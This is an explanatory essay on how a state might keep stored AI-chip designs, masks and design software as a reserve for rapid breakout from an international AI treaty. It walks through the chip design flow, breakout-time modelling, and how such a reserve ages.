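# Stored Chip Designs and Design Tools as a Means of Rapid Breakout from an AI Treaty

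## How an AI chip is made and what a treaty would monitor

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit or supervise these chips, mostly out of concern that AI development could end in catastrophe. A state that joined such an agreement could make no forbidden chips but keep a *design reserve* of finished chip designs, the software for revising them, and the licensed circuits they contain, for use after it withdrew.

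Stored designs could allow rapid breakout because an accelerator exists only as files for much of its development. A factory becomes involved only after engineers have settled the position of every transistor and wire, and nearly everything that inspectors would monitor under treaty proposals comes after that point.

### From specification to tape-out

Work on an accelerator starts with a specification and an architecture. Architects decide how many matrix-multiplication units the chip will have, how much memory will sit next to them, and how fast the chip must exchange data with neighbouring chips. They produce information in the form of documents and software models.

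Engineers then describe the logic in a hardware language such as Verilog. They call this source code RTL (register-transfer level) because it specifies how data move between registers, the chip's small internal stores, from one clock tick to the next. Like the output of the previous step, RTL is information. Most teams write only part of it themselves and license *IP blocks*, reusable circuit designs for standard jobs such as the interface between a processor and its memory, from specialist firms like Arm and Rambus.

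The next steps depend on *EDA software* (electronic design automation), the programs that engineers use to design chips, check them and prepare them for manufacture. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), a study from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that three vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold more than 85 percent of the market. A synthesis program turns the RTL into a network of standard cells, small ready-made circuits suited to one factory's process. A place-and-route program then positions the cells and draws the wires between them, over dozens of rounds. The result is a layout, a geometric description of a chip that still exists only as information.

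From synthesis onward, the design is specific to a particular manufacturing process. Designers work from a *process design kit* (PDK), a package of rules, device models and reference data supplied by the *fab*, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Fabs develop these kits jointly with the EDA vendors about two years before production starts, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, and the fabs dictate which checking programs a customer must use. A layout drawn for one fab's process therefore cannot be used at just any other fab.

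Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that verification, or checking the design for faults, takes roughly two-thirds of design time. Simulators run billions of test inputs through the logic description, and for large chips teams also use emulators, which are cabinets of special hardware that behave like the unbuilt chip. Emulators are physical equipment, but their output is information in the form of a record of faults to correct.

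The layout then goes through two sets of checks. *Signoff* tests timing, stray electrical effects and power supply under different combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. The "3-nanometre" generation (a trade label, not a measured length) involves 20 to 30 or more combinations, compared with five to seven at 28 nanometres. Physical verification checks the geometry against the fab's design rules, which number more than 25,000 at 3 nanometres, and confirms that the layout matches the intended circuit.

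This part of the work ends with *tape-out*, which IEEE's *Ic Design* defines as the delivery of a completed geometric database to the fab. This database, the *layout file*, describes the shapes on every layer of the chip and is usually in the GDSII format or its successor, OASIS. The design may have taken years of labour by this point, but no physical part of the chip exists yet.

### From masks to a working accelerator

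The first physical product is the *mask set*, the plates that carry the layout's patterns. DigiKey's *Understanding the chip design flow* explains that manufacturers make the masks from the final layout and use them to pattern wafers. A leading-edge set costs around $40 million, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Designers have a commercial reason to check so much beforehand, because a serious fault in the finished silicon requires a *respin*, a revised tape-out that costs $50–100 million and takes some months.

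In the next step, wafer processing, a lithography machine projects each mask's pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines etch away material, deposit new films and implant atoms that change the silicon's electrical behaviour. The cycle repeats layer by layer, and the lithography machine uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers. The finished wafer carries many copies of the processor, each called a *die*. The manufacturer probes the dies with test equipment, cuts up the wafer and keeps the dies that work.

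An accelerator also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which is made on a different production line. Memory makers stack memory dies and connect them vertically, so that the processor can draw data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory. In CoWoS, a packaging process from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the processor and several memory stacks sit side by side on a shared base that carries the fine wiring between them. After a final test, the accelerator is ready to go onto a circuit board and into a server.

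The trade guide AnySilicon's *ASIC Design Flow* ends its list of steps with the production ramp. The ramp deserves to be a separate step because, even after one good chip has proved the design, supplying thousands depends on how many wafers, memory stacks and packages the factories can make each month.

### Why the proposals concentrate on hardware

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, so regulating hardware is a convenient way to regulate AI. The most detailed draft treaty to date is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations that make up a training run). Enforcing that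 limit would require knowing where the computers are.

Inspectors could look for data centres or track the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips, partly because secret data centres may be hard to find and partly because better distributed training methods let many small sites work as one large one. Later evidence supports this preference. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, identified facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, but may miss smaller ones. If every new chip is registered as it leaves the factory, inspectors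 would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement.

Production is also unusually concentrated. Scher and colleagues write that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and think that only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten list three producers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and write that no packaging line rivals TSMC's in scale or yield. HBM can also help an inspector identify AI chips, because a large amount of it on a package is one of the features that distinguish an AI chip from, say, a phone processor.

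These shares describe the chain as Western analysts see it, and Scher and colleagues add that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces notable AI chips. That caveat is important here because stored layouts are useful only to a state that can get a suitable fab to print them, and a national supply chain outside the TSMC bottleneck would make that possible.

The draft is stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips, on the reasoning that an AI chip is useful for a few years while the machines that make it can keep producing chips for many. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry under its protection and then leaves.

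The proposed monitoring hardly covers chip design. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. Six of the eight proposals include tracking of chip production and three include fab inspections, but no category covers layouts, design software or IP blocks. Because they grouped similar measures together, their tables could have missed a provision on design, but such a provision would be uncommon. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring of production starts with fabrication. The last column of the table below shows which steps are in that draft's list of monitored activities.

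| Step | Product | Form | In the draft's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | Documents, software models | Information | No |
| Logic description | RTL code, with licensed IP blocks | Information | No |
| Synthesis, placement and routing | Layout | Information | No |
| Verification and signoff | Fault records, corrected layout | Information | No |
| Tape-out | Layout file delivered to the fab | Information | No |
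| Mask making | Mask set | Object | Not named |
| Wafer processing | Processor dies | Object | Yes |
| Memory production | HBM stacks | Object | Yes |
| Packaging and test | Working accelerator | Object | Yes |
| Assembly | Server | Object | Yes |

The draft also extends monitoring to "key inputs" and leaves their definition to a later annex, so masks might yet come under it.

### The position in December 2026

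No treaty limiting AI chips appears to be in force as of early December 2026, and the United States and China, whose consent would matter most, have agreed on much less. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue covers the exchange of testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

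The existing limits on chips are export controls that the United States imposes on other countries and can change by itself. Under these controls, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can obtain with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The White House also has an accord with AI companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but no other state is a party to it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes how the accord is being implemented.

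Support for stronger measures comes mainly from outside Washington and Beijing. Twenty-two political leaders asked the United Nations in September to consider a body that could verify compliance with AI standards, but neither the US nor China signed, as The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* notes. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit in November that he opposed any global regulation that might restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. American and Chinese scholars continue to study the subject together. The most recent example is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), which treats verification as possible but limited. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist. Chip treaties exist only as drafts for now, so the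 problem of a country keeping a reserve of designs and tools to break out of one can be considered in advance.

### Breakout and breakout time

*Breakout* means leaving a treaty, or openly breaking it, to gain a capability the treaty limits before the other parties can respond. Scher and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a party's attempt to create artificial superintelligence before anyone can stop it. In either sense, breakout differs from secret cheating. Inspections can expose a hidden factory, but they do little to stop a government that announces its withdrawal and starts work openly. The other parties can respond with sanctions, diplomacy and, as a last resort, sabotage or force, all of which take time to organise.

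*Breakout time* is the time from the decision to break out to having a stated quantity of working capability. The definition has to include the quantity because breakout time depends so much on it. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Doing the same in a week would take about 1,600 H100s, if the work divided perfectly. A state would face different manufacturing problems in making 16 chips, 1,600 chips, or the 100,000 or more needed to match the largest commercial clusters.

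The draft treaty would let existing AI chips keep running under supervision. Scher and colleagues concede that this could make breakout time too short, since a withdrawing state could seize the chips it already had. They suggest that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them. To guard against rapid breakout, they propose controlling the physical chips by gathering them into declared sites, where other states could disable them if necessary, and by allowing caps on yearly production so that no party accumulates spare capacity.

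So what follows if a state has finished the information steps before it withdraws? A rough model helps to frame the answer. Let *D* be the time for design up to tape-out, *M* for masks, *W* for wafer processing, *H* for obtaining enough HBM, and *P* for packaging, test and the ramp to the stated quantity. Memory production can run in parallel with the rest, so a state that starts from nothing needs

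max(*D* + *M* + *W*, *H*) + *P*,

while a state with a finished and correct layout needs

max(*M* + *W*, *H*) + *P*.

The difference is at most *D*. It equals *D* when the processor takes longer than the memory even if its layout already exists, and it is zero when the memory takes longer than design, masks and wafers together. The model also assumes that the state has a fab able to print the layout and that the layout works the first time.

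## What counts as a reserve of chip designs

Chip companies keep old layouts as a matter of routine, so a state with a large chip industry would hold many of them on the day it joined a treaty. A definition that counted all of them as preparation for breakout could not distinguish a state that planned to leave from one that merely had chip companies. A set of designs, with the software and licensed blocks needed to use it, is therefore a design reserve only if it meets three conditions:

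1. Engineers can use it at a fab that the state can rely on.
2. It shortens the route to chips that the treaty forbids or limits.
3. Someone deliberately keeps it usable for that purpose.

Masks and part-processed wafers that a fab has made from the designs also belong to the reserve.

A stored chip design is usable only if its holder has access to a fab that runs the process it was laid out for. Biren, a Shanghai start-up, ran into this problem in 2022. It had designed an AI chip for TSMC's 7-nanometre process and claimed that the chip outperformed Nvidia's A100, an accelerator that new US rules had barred from China. TSMC and Biren reviewed the design and concluded that its specifications fell outside the restrictions, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Clarke (2022), citing a Bloomberg story, reported in *TSMC stops work on Chinese AI chip amid sanctions confusion* that TSMC nevertheless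 stopped making the chips while it ensured compliance. Biren still had its design, but it could not simply send the layout to another fab because it was made for TSMC's process.

Engineers can also judge from specifications alone whether a stored design is for a chip that the treaty would limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues measures computing capacity by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Engineers can estimate this score for an unbuilt chip from its number of arithmetic units and its intended clock speed.

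Whether a design shortens the route depends on the baseline, and a sensible one is a state that has competent engineers but only public material to start from. The route here is the processor's own path, *D* + *M* + *W* in the model above, rather than the whole breakout time. If whole breakout time were used, a layout would stop being a reserve whenever memory was the slowest item and become one again as soon as the state found more HBM.

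Deliberately maintaining a reserve of chip designs requires decisions and spending. For example, a government might pay engineers to move a forbidden accelerator's layout to a newer domestic process, or a company might store masks that no permitted customer needs. Purpose is the hardest condition to prove because the same work might be done for commercial reasons.

### If intent did not matter

Without the condition about intent, the definition describes latency, the technical ability to acquire a capability whether or not anyone intends to. Writers on nuclear weapons distinguish latency from hedging, a deliberate policy of keeping the option open. The United States would then have a reserve as long as Nvidia could still have the H100 made from its files, even if nobody in government had decided to keep one. The parties would have to either order companies to delete their product archives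 or accept that almost every state with a chip industry held a reserve.

A good practical argument for the looser version is that inspectors can examine a capability more easily than a motive. Scher and colleagues take this approach elsewhere in their draft, which treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developers wanted. The draft's definition of AI chips may also cover hardware made for another purpose, if someone could effectively repurpose it for AI.

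Such a presumption suits conduct that a treaty already forbids, but it suits old layouts less well because innocent companies keep them too. Intent makes no immediate difference to estimates of breakout time, because a fab can manufacture an archived layout just as quickly whether or not anyone had planned to use it. Intent matters more over the years, as unmaintained material becomes harder to use. It also matters when judging whether a state is acting in good faith.

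### A ladder of readiness

The table lists reserves from least to most ready, based on how much work would remain. At every stage, the state would still need HBM, packaging and testing to turn dies into accelerators.

| What the state holds | Work left before it has processor dies | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and logic code | Layout, signoff, masks, all wafer processing | Information |
| Completed layout | Masks, all wafer processing, and a respin if the silicon is faulty | Information |
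| Silicon-proven layout | Masks, all wafer processing | Information |
| Masks in storage | All wafer processing | Countable object |
| Part-processed wafers | The remaining layers | Countable object |

The closer a stored design is to production, the less flexible it is. Logic code suits a state that does not yet know where it will manufacture, because a layout works with only one manufacturing process and a mask set makes only one version of one chip.

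A layout is *silicon-proven* if a fab has made the chip and engineers have tested it, but it can still have production problems. Nvidia had to change a mask for its Blackwell accelerators to improve production yield, the share of good dies per wafer. Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said no functional changes were necessary. It also cited an earlier report of a delay of three months or more. A state that had stored the layout from before this correction would have had a working design but would still have needed to fix the yield problem.

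In 2011, Intel found a fault in a chipset (a companion chip to a processor) after shipping about 8 million units. One badly biased transistor could leak more current over time and eventually disable some of the connections to disk drives. *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Shimpi, 2011) explains that a revision introduced the fault. Intel could reproduce it only in long tests at high temperature and voltage. A few working samples are therefore weak evidence that a design is ready for mass production, and a reserve should contain the right revision and a record of its known faults.

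Counting chip designs becomes useful once someone has made the masks, because a mask set is in one place at a time, while one copy of a design file serves as well as a hundred. Part-processed wafers can also be counted, and they limit the size of the reserve, since a state with 1,000 of them can finish only the dies on those wafers before it has to start new ones. Arms control has long experience with physical items. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states under nuclear nonproliferation treaties declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and how inspectors check the accounts.

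Part of the chip industry was built on holding part-processed wafers. Makers of gate arrays produce wafers of generic logic cells before they know the customer's circuit, then use the final metal masks to wire the cells together for a particular design, as Design & Reuse's *Gate-array-like processes gain ground* explains. eASIC reduced the customer-specific part to a single layer of *vias*, the vertical connections between layers of wiring. Its 45-nanometre chips took six weeks from tape-out to first silicon, according to Electronic Design's *45-nm Via-Programmable ASICs Add High-Speed I/O Transceivers To Feature Mix*. Engineers had to create and verify only the via layer, because the expensive checking of the base array was already complete, EEJournal (2015) notes. By 2015 customers were using the technology to accelerate computation as well as for ordinary logic.

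The six-week figure comes from an old and much simpler process, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a modern accelerator. A generic array also generally gives a larger and slower chip than a fully custom design. But these products blur the line between information and objects. An inspector could count a stock of generic wafers and still not know what they would become, because that depends on the last few masks, which might exist only as files.

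### What a design reserve is not

Hidden chips are finished accelerators that a state has failed to declare. They need only power, cooling and a network, so they can shorten breakout far more than any design can. Hidden fab equipment provides manufacturing capacity but not a chip design. A secret production line could, however, make an otherwise useless stored layout usable.

Officials have worried more openly about physical stocks than about designs. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defends imposing the October 2022 chip controls quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Companies would have a similar incentive to stockpile between a treaty's signature and its entry into force, and they could use that time to finish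 layouts as well as to buy machines.

Stolen material belongs to a reserve if it meets the same three conditions as any other material. Knowing that a design was stolen tells us little about its readiness. Stolen logic code could save a state a good deal of work even if its fabs could not use the matching layout, but the state would still lack the engineers who know why the design looks as it does.

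A reserve of chip designs most closely resembles an ordinary company archive. Firms go back to old designs to fix faults and to reuse circuits in new products. The transistor behind Intel's 2011 fault, for example, was left over from an earlier design and no longer had a function. Old accelerator files are therefore poor evidence of a plan to break a treaty. Work that no permitted product could justify, such as adapting a banned accelerator to each new domestic manufacturing process, would be much better evidence.

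### Hard cases

Suppose a company sold an accelerator before the treaty, and the chip's design files and masks survive. If the fab still runs the process, the state could start making new dies at once. The masks may have a legitimate use, because the draft by Scher and colleagues lets AI chip production continue where monitoring works. In that case they are ordinary production tools, although they could also be used to exceed a cap. But if the company keeps the masks after the last permitted order, and the fab keeps the old process available without customers for it, the archive gradually becomes a reserve.

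A permitted graphics chip with disabled features is harder to classify. Manufacturers can restrict a finished chip by blowing *fuses*, tiny on-chip elements that record a setting permanently. Nvidia's chips for China show how close a permitted chip can be to a forbidden one, although it is unclear whether Nvidia used fuses to restrict them. The October 2022 US export controls applied to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and met other criteria. Nvidia responded with the A800, which exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100, according to Verdict. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* describes the A800 as essentially an A100 with a slower interconnect. The H800 followed, with roughly half the interconnect speed of the H100, but Nvidia declined to tell reporters exactly how the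 two differed, according to Data Center Dynamics.

The US rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden speed, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), so Nvidia insisted that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. A 2020 correction published on GovInfo had already extended another entry in the controls from chips that perform certain functions to chips that are programmable to do so. The Biden administration still moved against the A800 and H800 a year after the rule, Fortune (2023) reported, and the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the technical criteria.

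How the manufacturer applies the restriction matters a great deal for a treaty. If owners could reverse it with software, permitted chips would amount to a stock of hidden accelerators that could be unlocked without a fab. If the manufacturer instead blew fuses on the chips, those already sold would stay within the limit, but it could make more from the same masks and leave the fuses intact. The manufacturer would therefore have a silicon-proven layout and working masks for the forbidden version, which a country that had only bought the restricted chips would lack. This reserve would be at the factory, as a by-product of lawful production until someone decided to keep it for breakout.

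A permitted chip could also be a problem if changing only a few of its metal layers would turn it into an accelerator. A chip's transistors sit beneath several layers of metal wiring that connect them, so changing the wiring requires only a few new masks. Intel fixed a fault in its Sandy Bridge chipset this way, by cutting off the voltage to an unwanted transistor. It announced the fault on 31 January 2011 and planned to ship corrected chips in late February and return to full production by April, according to eWeek's *Intel Chipset Design Flaw for 'Sandy Bridge' Chips Will Cost Time, Money*.

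That was a small repair to a product already in mass production. Turning a graphics chip into a competitive accelerator would be far more ambitious, because new wiring can connect only the transistors already on the die. The permitted chip would have to carry idle matrix units and memory interfaces, and its maker would pay for the extra silicon in every unit. A state that accepted this cost and kept designs for the alternative metal layers on file would have a very advanced design reserve. Idle circuits alone would be weaker evidence of a reserve, as Intel's leftover transistor shows. A test of what a chip can be programmed to do would not detect this arrangement, because no program can rewire a finished chip.

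Any state can download an open-source accelerator design, so having a copy does not count as a reserve. If the design consists of logic code, it is also at the stage furthest from manufacture. A state creates a reserve when it adds the private work that the public version lacks, such as a layout for a domestic fab and lengthy verification, and keeps the result for later use.

Files that an ally holds count only if the state can depend on getting them, or chips made from them, when it breaks out. A standing agreement backed by compatible tools and a suitable fab could meet that condition, but general goodwill would not be enough because the ally might refuse once sanctions threatened its own companies. TSMC was Biren's commercial supplier, not its ally, but its halt to production shows how quickly outside pressure can cut a chip designer off from the factory it needs.

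## What a finished chip layout contains and how it ages

A fab needs much more than a layout file to make working accelerators, and most of the other material ages faster than the file. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) traces the GDSII format back to 1978 and describes it as still the dominant way to exchange mask data, so a fab could probably open a layout that was decades old. According to the primer, the finished layout takes up several gigabytes, but one chip's complete definition and test material can fill several petabytes, roughly a million times as much.

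### What goes with the layout

GlobalFoundries' *Essential Tapeout Checklist* for a 180-nanometre process has only three formal requirements. The file must be hierarchical, meaning that it stores a repeated circuit once and refers back to it. It must also include every layer the designers drew or generated, and the design must pass the fab's design-rule check.

In practice, a fab requires more paperwork. *Tapeout*, an online guide to submitting a research chip for TSMC's 65-nanometre process through a broker, requires a summary of every design-rule run, a request to waive each remaining violation, and a checksum, a short code used to check whether a file has changed. The final layout must also contain *fill*, dummy shapes that even out the density of material on each layer. If the broker arranges packaging, the team also submits a diagram of the wires between the chip and its package.

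A design team's own copy of a chip layout may have gaps where circuits licensed from outside vendors belong. Europractice (2025), a service that gives smaller customers access to fabs, explains that vendors send these circuits, known as IP blocks, directly to a TSMC team. The team merges them into the customer's layout and can ask for a new submission over a typing error or a missing file. A reserve would therefore need the merged version.

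Synopsys' *Guidelines for Successful IP Integration and Tapeout* recommends comparing the merged blocks with the vendor's originals, layer by layer, to confirm that the layout contains the right versions. The comparison is especially useful for read-only memory (ROM), whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the chip's geometry. Any firmware in ROM is part of the layout, so correcting it requires new masks.

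Making the dies is only part of the job, so a usable accelerator package also contains:

- **Test patterns.** Design software calculates input sequences that expose manufacturing faults, and engineers build chains of registers into the chip so that a tester can load the inputs and read the results. These tests also show which faulty sections the maker can switch off. Wong and colleagues note that Nvidia's graphics processors almost never have all their compute units enabled, so a state that could sell or use only perfect dies would throw most of its output away.
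- **The package design.** It covers the wiring between dies, the power supply and the removal of heat. AMD's MI455X has 12 logic dies on two manufacturing processes, so a reserve copy of such a product would need several layouts and two working processes.
- **The memory interface.** These circuits at the edge of the processor have to match one generation of HBM electrically and physically.
- **Firmware and a compiler.** Firmware starts and controls the chip. The compiler translates an AI model into the chip's own instructions, and without one the owner could do very little with the hardware.

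### Why a layout belongs to one process

A layout depends on thousands of assumptions about the fab that will print it. The most visible are the design rules, which set the minimum widths, spacings and densities that the fab can reliably manufacture. Another fab with different machines has different limits, and even shapes that satisfy both fabs' rules may behave differently once printed.

The standard cells are equally specific to the process. Wong and colleagues write that a library for a process such as TSMC's N2 contains tens of thousands of cells, with several versions of each logic gate. The versions differ in drive strength and in threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor turns on. TSMC's modern processes have six or more threshold options, while Intel's initial 18A process had three. A design that relied on six would need many of its cells replaced to work with three. Migrating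 the cell library is the first step in moving a design to another fab and causes the most rework, so the move is a substantial redesign.

Transistor models tell the design software how fast each cell switches and how much power it uses. Engineers use them to check two limits on every path between registers. Let *t*max and *t*min be the longest and shortest delays along a path, *s* the time for which data must be stable before a clock tick, *h* the time for which it must remain stable afterwards, *k* the worst difference in the clock's arrival time, and *T* the interval between ticks. In simplified form, the chip works if

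*t*max + *s* + *k* ≤ *T* and *t*min ≥ *h* + *k*.

If the left side of the first condition adds up to 0.2 nanoseconds, the chip can run at 5 gigahertz with no margin. If the fab then changes its recipe and the path becomes 5 percent slower, the total rises to 0.21 nanoseconds and the limit falls to about 4.8 gigahertz. The owner can compensate by slowing the clock. Faster transistors can cause a worse problem, because *t*min shrinks while delays in the clock wiring may stay the same. New data can then overwrite old data before a register has captured it. Changing the clock speed cannot fix this, because *T* does not appear in the second condition. Engineers have to add delay to the path and make new masks.

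SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die, is also sensitive to recipe changes. An accelerator holds much of its working data there, and the fab supplies software that generates SRAM blocks for its own process. Each memory cell depends on the relative strengths of its transistors. If a recipe change upsets that balance, some cells may lose their contents or fail to store new values. Changes to the metal layers can cause other failures, such as excessive voltage drops or wires that wear out early.

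Fabs change their processes even after production starts. The first versions of a process design kit use only simulation data. Version 0.5 adds early measurements from silicon, version 0.9 covers the full range of operating conditions, and version 1.0 is for production. Intel's 18A kit reached version 0.3 in September 2022 and version 1.0 in July 2024, and the first 18A product launched in January 2026. Later releases can add rules about shapes that have caused manufacturing problems. An archive therefore needs to record the kit version as well as the process name, and a layout drawn with an early kit may never have suited the production line.

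Even mature processes have current rule files. *Design rule check (DRC)*, from the same guide to TSMC's 65-nanometre process, says that TSMC required the latest set, which was version 2.6.2a in April 2026. A Cadence forum thread, *new DRC rule(s) added to new(er) gpdk045 versions?*, gives a small example of what an update can do. GS202507021424 described a cell that passed every check under version 2.0 of a generic training kit but broke a new rule on the spacing of wire ends under version 6.0.

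An old chip design may still work even if it violates a newer rule. The 65-nanometre guide lists several kinds of error that TSMC has previously waived, including small shortfalls in density. A state that controlled its own fab could go further and rely on the old checks, especially if the line had already made the chip and its manufacturing process had not changed. This would risk lower yield, because some of the newer rules are there to prevent defects that the fab found in production.

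### Simulated and silicon-proven designs

A layout that has passed every simulation check its engineers thought to run can still fail when hardware, firmware and real workloads are first combined. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes designs that fail as complete products even though their individual blocks are correct and their software boots on an emulator.

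At the leading edge, a respin delays the product by 6–12 months, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. If every layer changed, new masks would account for 40 to 80 percent of the respin's $50–100 million cost. Engineers call each revision of a chip a *stepping* and label the first A0. A move from A0 to A1 is usually a much smaller repair that changes only some of the metal layers, while a move to B0 means repeating the verification and usually replacing the whole mask set. Wong and colleagues write that A0 rarely goes into production, and that Intel's much-delayed Sapphire Rapids processor reached E5.

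Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5 percent of respondents working on chip projects reported first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, the survey's lead researcher, Harry Foster, said the rate had historically been around 30 percent and had fallen to 24 percent in the survey before 2024's.

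The long decline is less certain than those numbers suggest. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the company recruited participants from industry lists until 2022 and has used a sample provider since 2024, so results from the two periods are not directly comparable. The latest sample is also small. Siemens EDA's summary of the main findings, *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), counts 320 participants from chip projects, and 5 percent of them would be 16 people. If the sample were random, the margin of error on that 5 percent would be about 2.4 percentage points either way. Siemens sells verification software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and the trade press mostly repeats its survey. Wong and colleagues support the general picture from their own knowledge of the industry but do not give their own success rate.

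Commercial firms respin chips that work but miss a target for speed, power or reliability, so 5 percent is not the chance that a stored, untested layout produces something useful. A state in a hurry might accept a slower clock, use firmware to work around a fault or disable part of the chip.

The state's own experience also matters. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says that the decline in first-silicon success up to 2024 was especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that had begun designing their own chips. A new government design team would be more like those companies than like Nvidia, so it seems sensible to assume at least one respin.

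A silicon-proven layout has already gone through this process, but the proof holds only for the recipe in use at the time.

### How the parts age

**Processes.** Some manufacturing processes stay in use for a long time. TSMC was still taking 65-nanometre designs in 2026, and SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, for which Google helped publish an open design kit in 2020, uses technology more than 20 years old. These processes survive because customers still want them. A treaty that ended most accelerator production could remove the main customers for an advanced process, and the fab might then convert the line to other work. After that, the stored layout would be useful mainly as a reference for designing a new one.

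**Memory.** HBM generations change faster than that. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM3, so a processor laid out for HBM3 has the wrong connections for an HBM4 stack, even if its designers can reuse part of the memory controller. AMD's MI455X already uses HBM4. Memory makers have little reason to keep producing an old generation for a customer that may never place an order, so a reserve of designs that use an old generation would need either its own stock of that memory or a state that could restart production.

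**Masks.** Masks can deteriorate in use and in storage. *Study of aging behaviour on 193nm Phase Shift Masks* (Dufaye, Thivolle and colleagues, 2017) describes how exposure to 193-nanometre light, together with time, makes oxide grow on the edges of the chrome pattern. The growth changes the dimensions of the printed features unevenly across the mask. Masks can also develop *haze*, crystals that form when light activates contaminants on or near the mask. The supplier Entegris says the reaction continues after the mask goes back into its storage pod.

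This chemistry slightly favours a reserve. Entegris describes the contaminants as harmless until laser light activates them, so masks that a fab has never used, or has used only for a pilot batch, should last longer than masks from a busy production line. Good storage also helps. *Reticle haze control* (Kishkovich, Kielbaso and Halbmaier, 2010) reports that low-humidity storage had become standard in the industry, and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC says it keeps masks in a controlled environment and inspects them regularly. In *Repell, Reclean, & Recycling*, the mask maker Toppan offers cleaning and recertification, and it compares each mask with its original inspection data, so the state should keep those data with the masks.

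Most of this evidence concerns masks for 193-nanometre light. EUV masks reflect light instead of letting it through, so they may age differently. A mask can also become obsolete without deteriorating. Before the mask is made, software distorts the layout's shapes to compensate for the lithography machine's optics, and a different machine or different settings may require different distortions.

**Engineers.** A design team's knowledge is harder to store than its files. Wong and colleagues report that a third of the US semiconductor workforce is over 55, so retirement alone could remove part of a team within a few years. They also describe how verification engineers use experience from earlier projects to decide which rare combinations of events to test. Good records preserve some of this knowledge but are less likely to capture assumptions the original team took for granted.

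**Software.** Old design programs may run well on old computers if the licence still allows it, but replacing one causes problems. Kundojjala and colleagues point out that changing the synthesis program means repeating placement, routing, signoff and physical verification. TSMC (2026) certifies programs separately for each process and task, so an archived program may have no approval for a newer process. The compiler ages because AI researchers keep inventing new kinds of model, and somebody has to update the compiler to handle them. A team could continue that work with a few sample chips or an emulator.

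A chip design also ages as newer chips outperform it, but a treaty might slow this. If the treaty bans building better accelerators, a five-year-old design could still be close to the best available.

### A layout stored for five years

Suppose a national fab makes and tests a pilot batch of an accelerator in 2027. The state then stores the merged layout, the masks and everything else described above, and takes them out in 2032. By then, several ordinary changes have occurred. The fab still runs the process but has revised its recipe and design rules, the memory makers have moved to a newer HBM generation, and half the engineers have left.

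| Part | What still works | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| Layout file | The file opens and its checksum matches | Nothing |
| Design-rule results | They show that the chip met the 2027 rules | Run the 2032 checks, then repair or waive new violations |
| Timing and power results | They describe the old recipe | Repeat them with current transistor and wire models |
| Masks | Most are probably usable | Inspect, clean and recertify them; replace any altered layers |
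| Memory interface | It works with the 2027 generation of HBM | Find old stacks or redesign the interface |
| Package design | It fits the old memory and packaging line | Confirm that the line can still build it |
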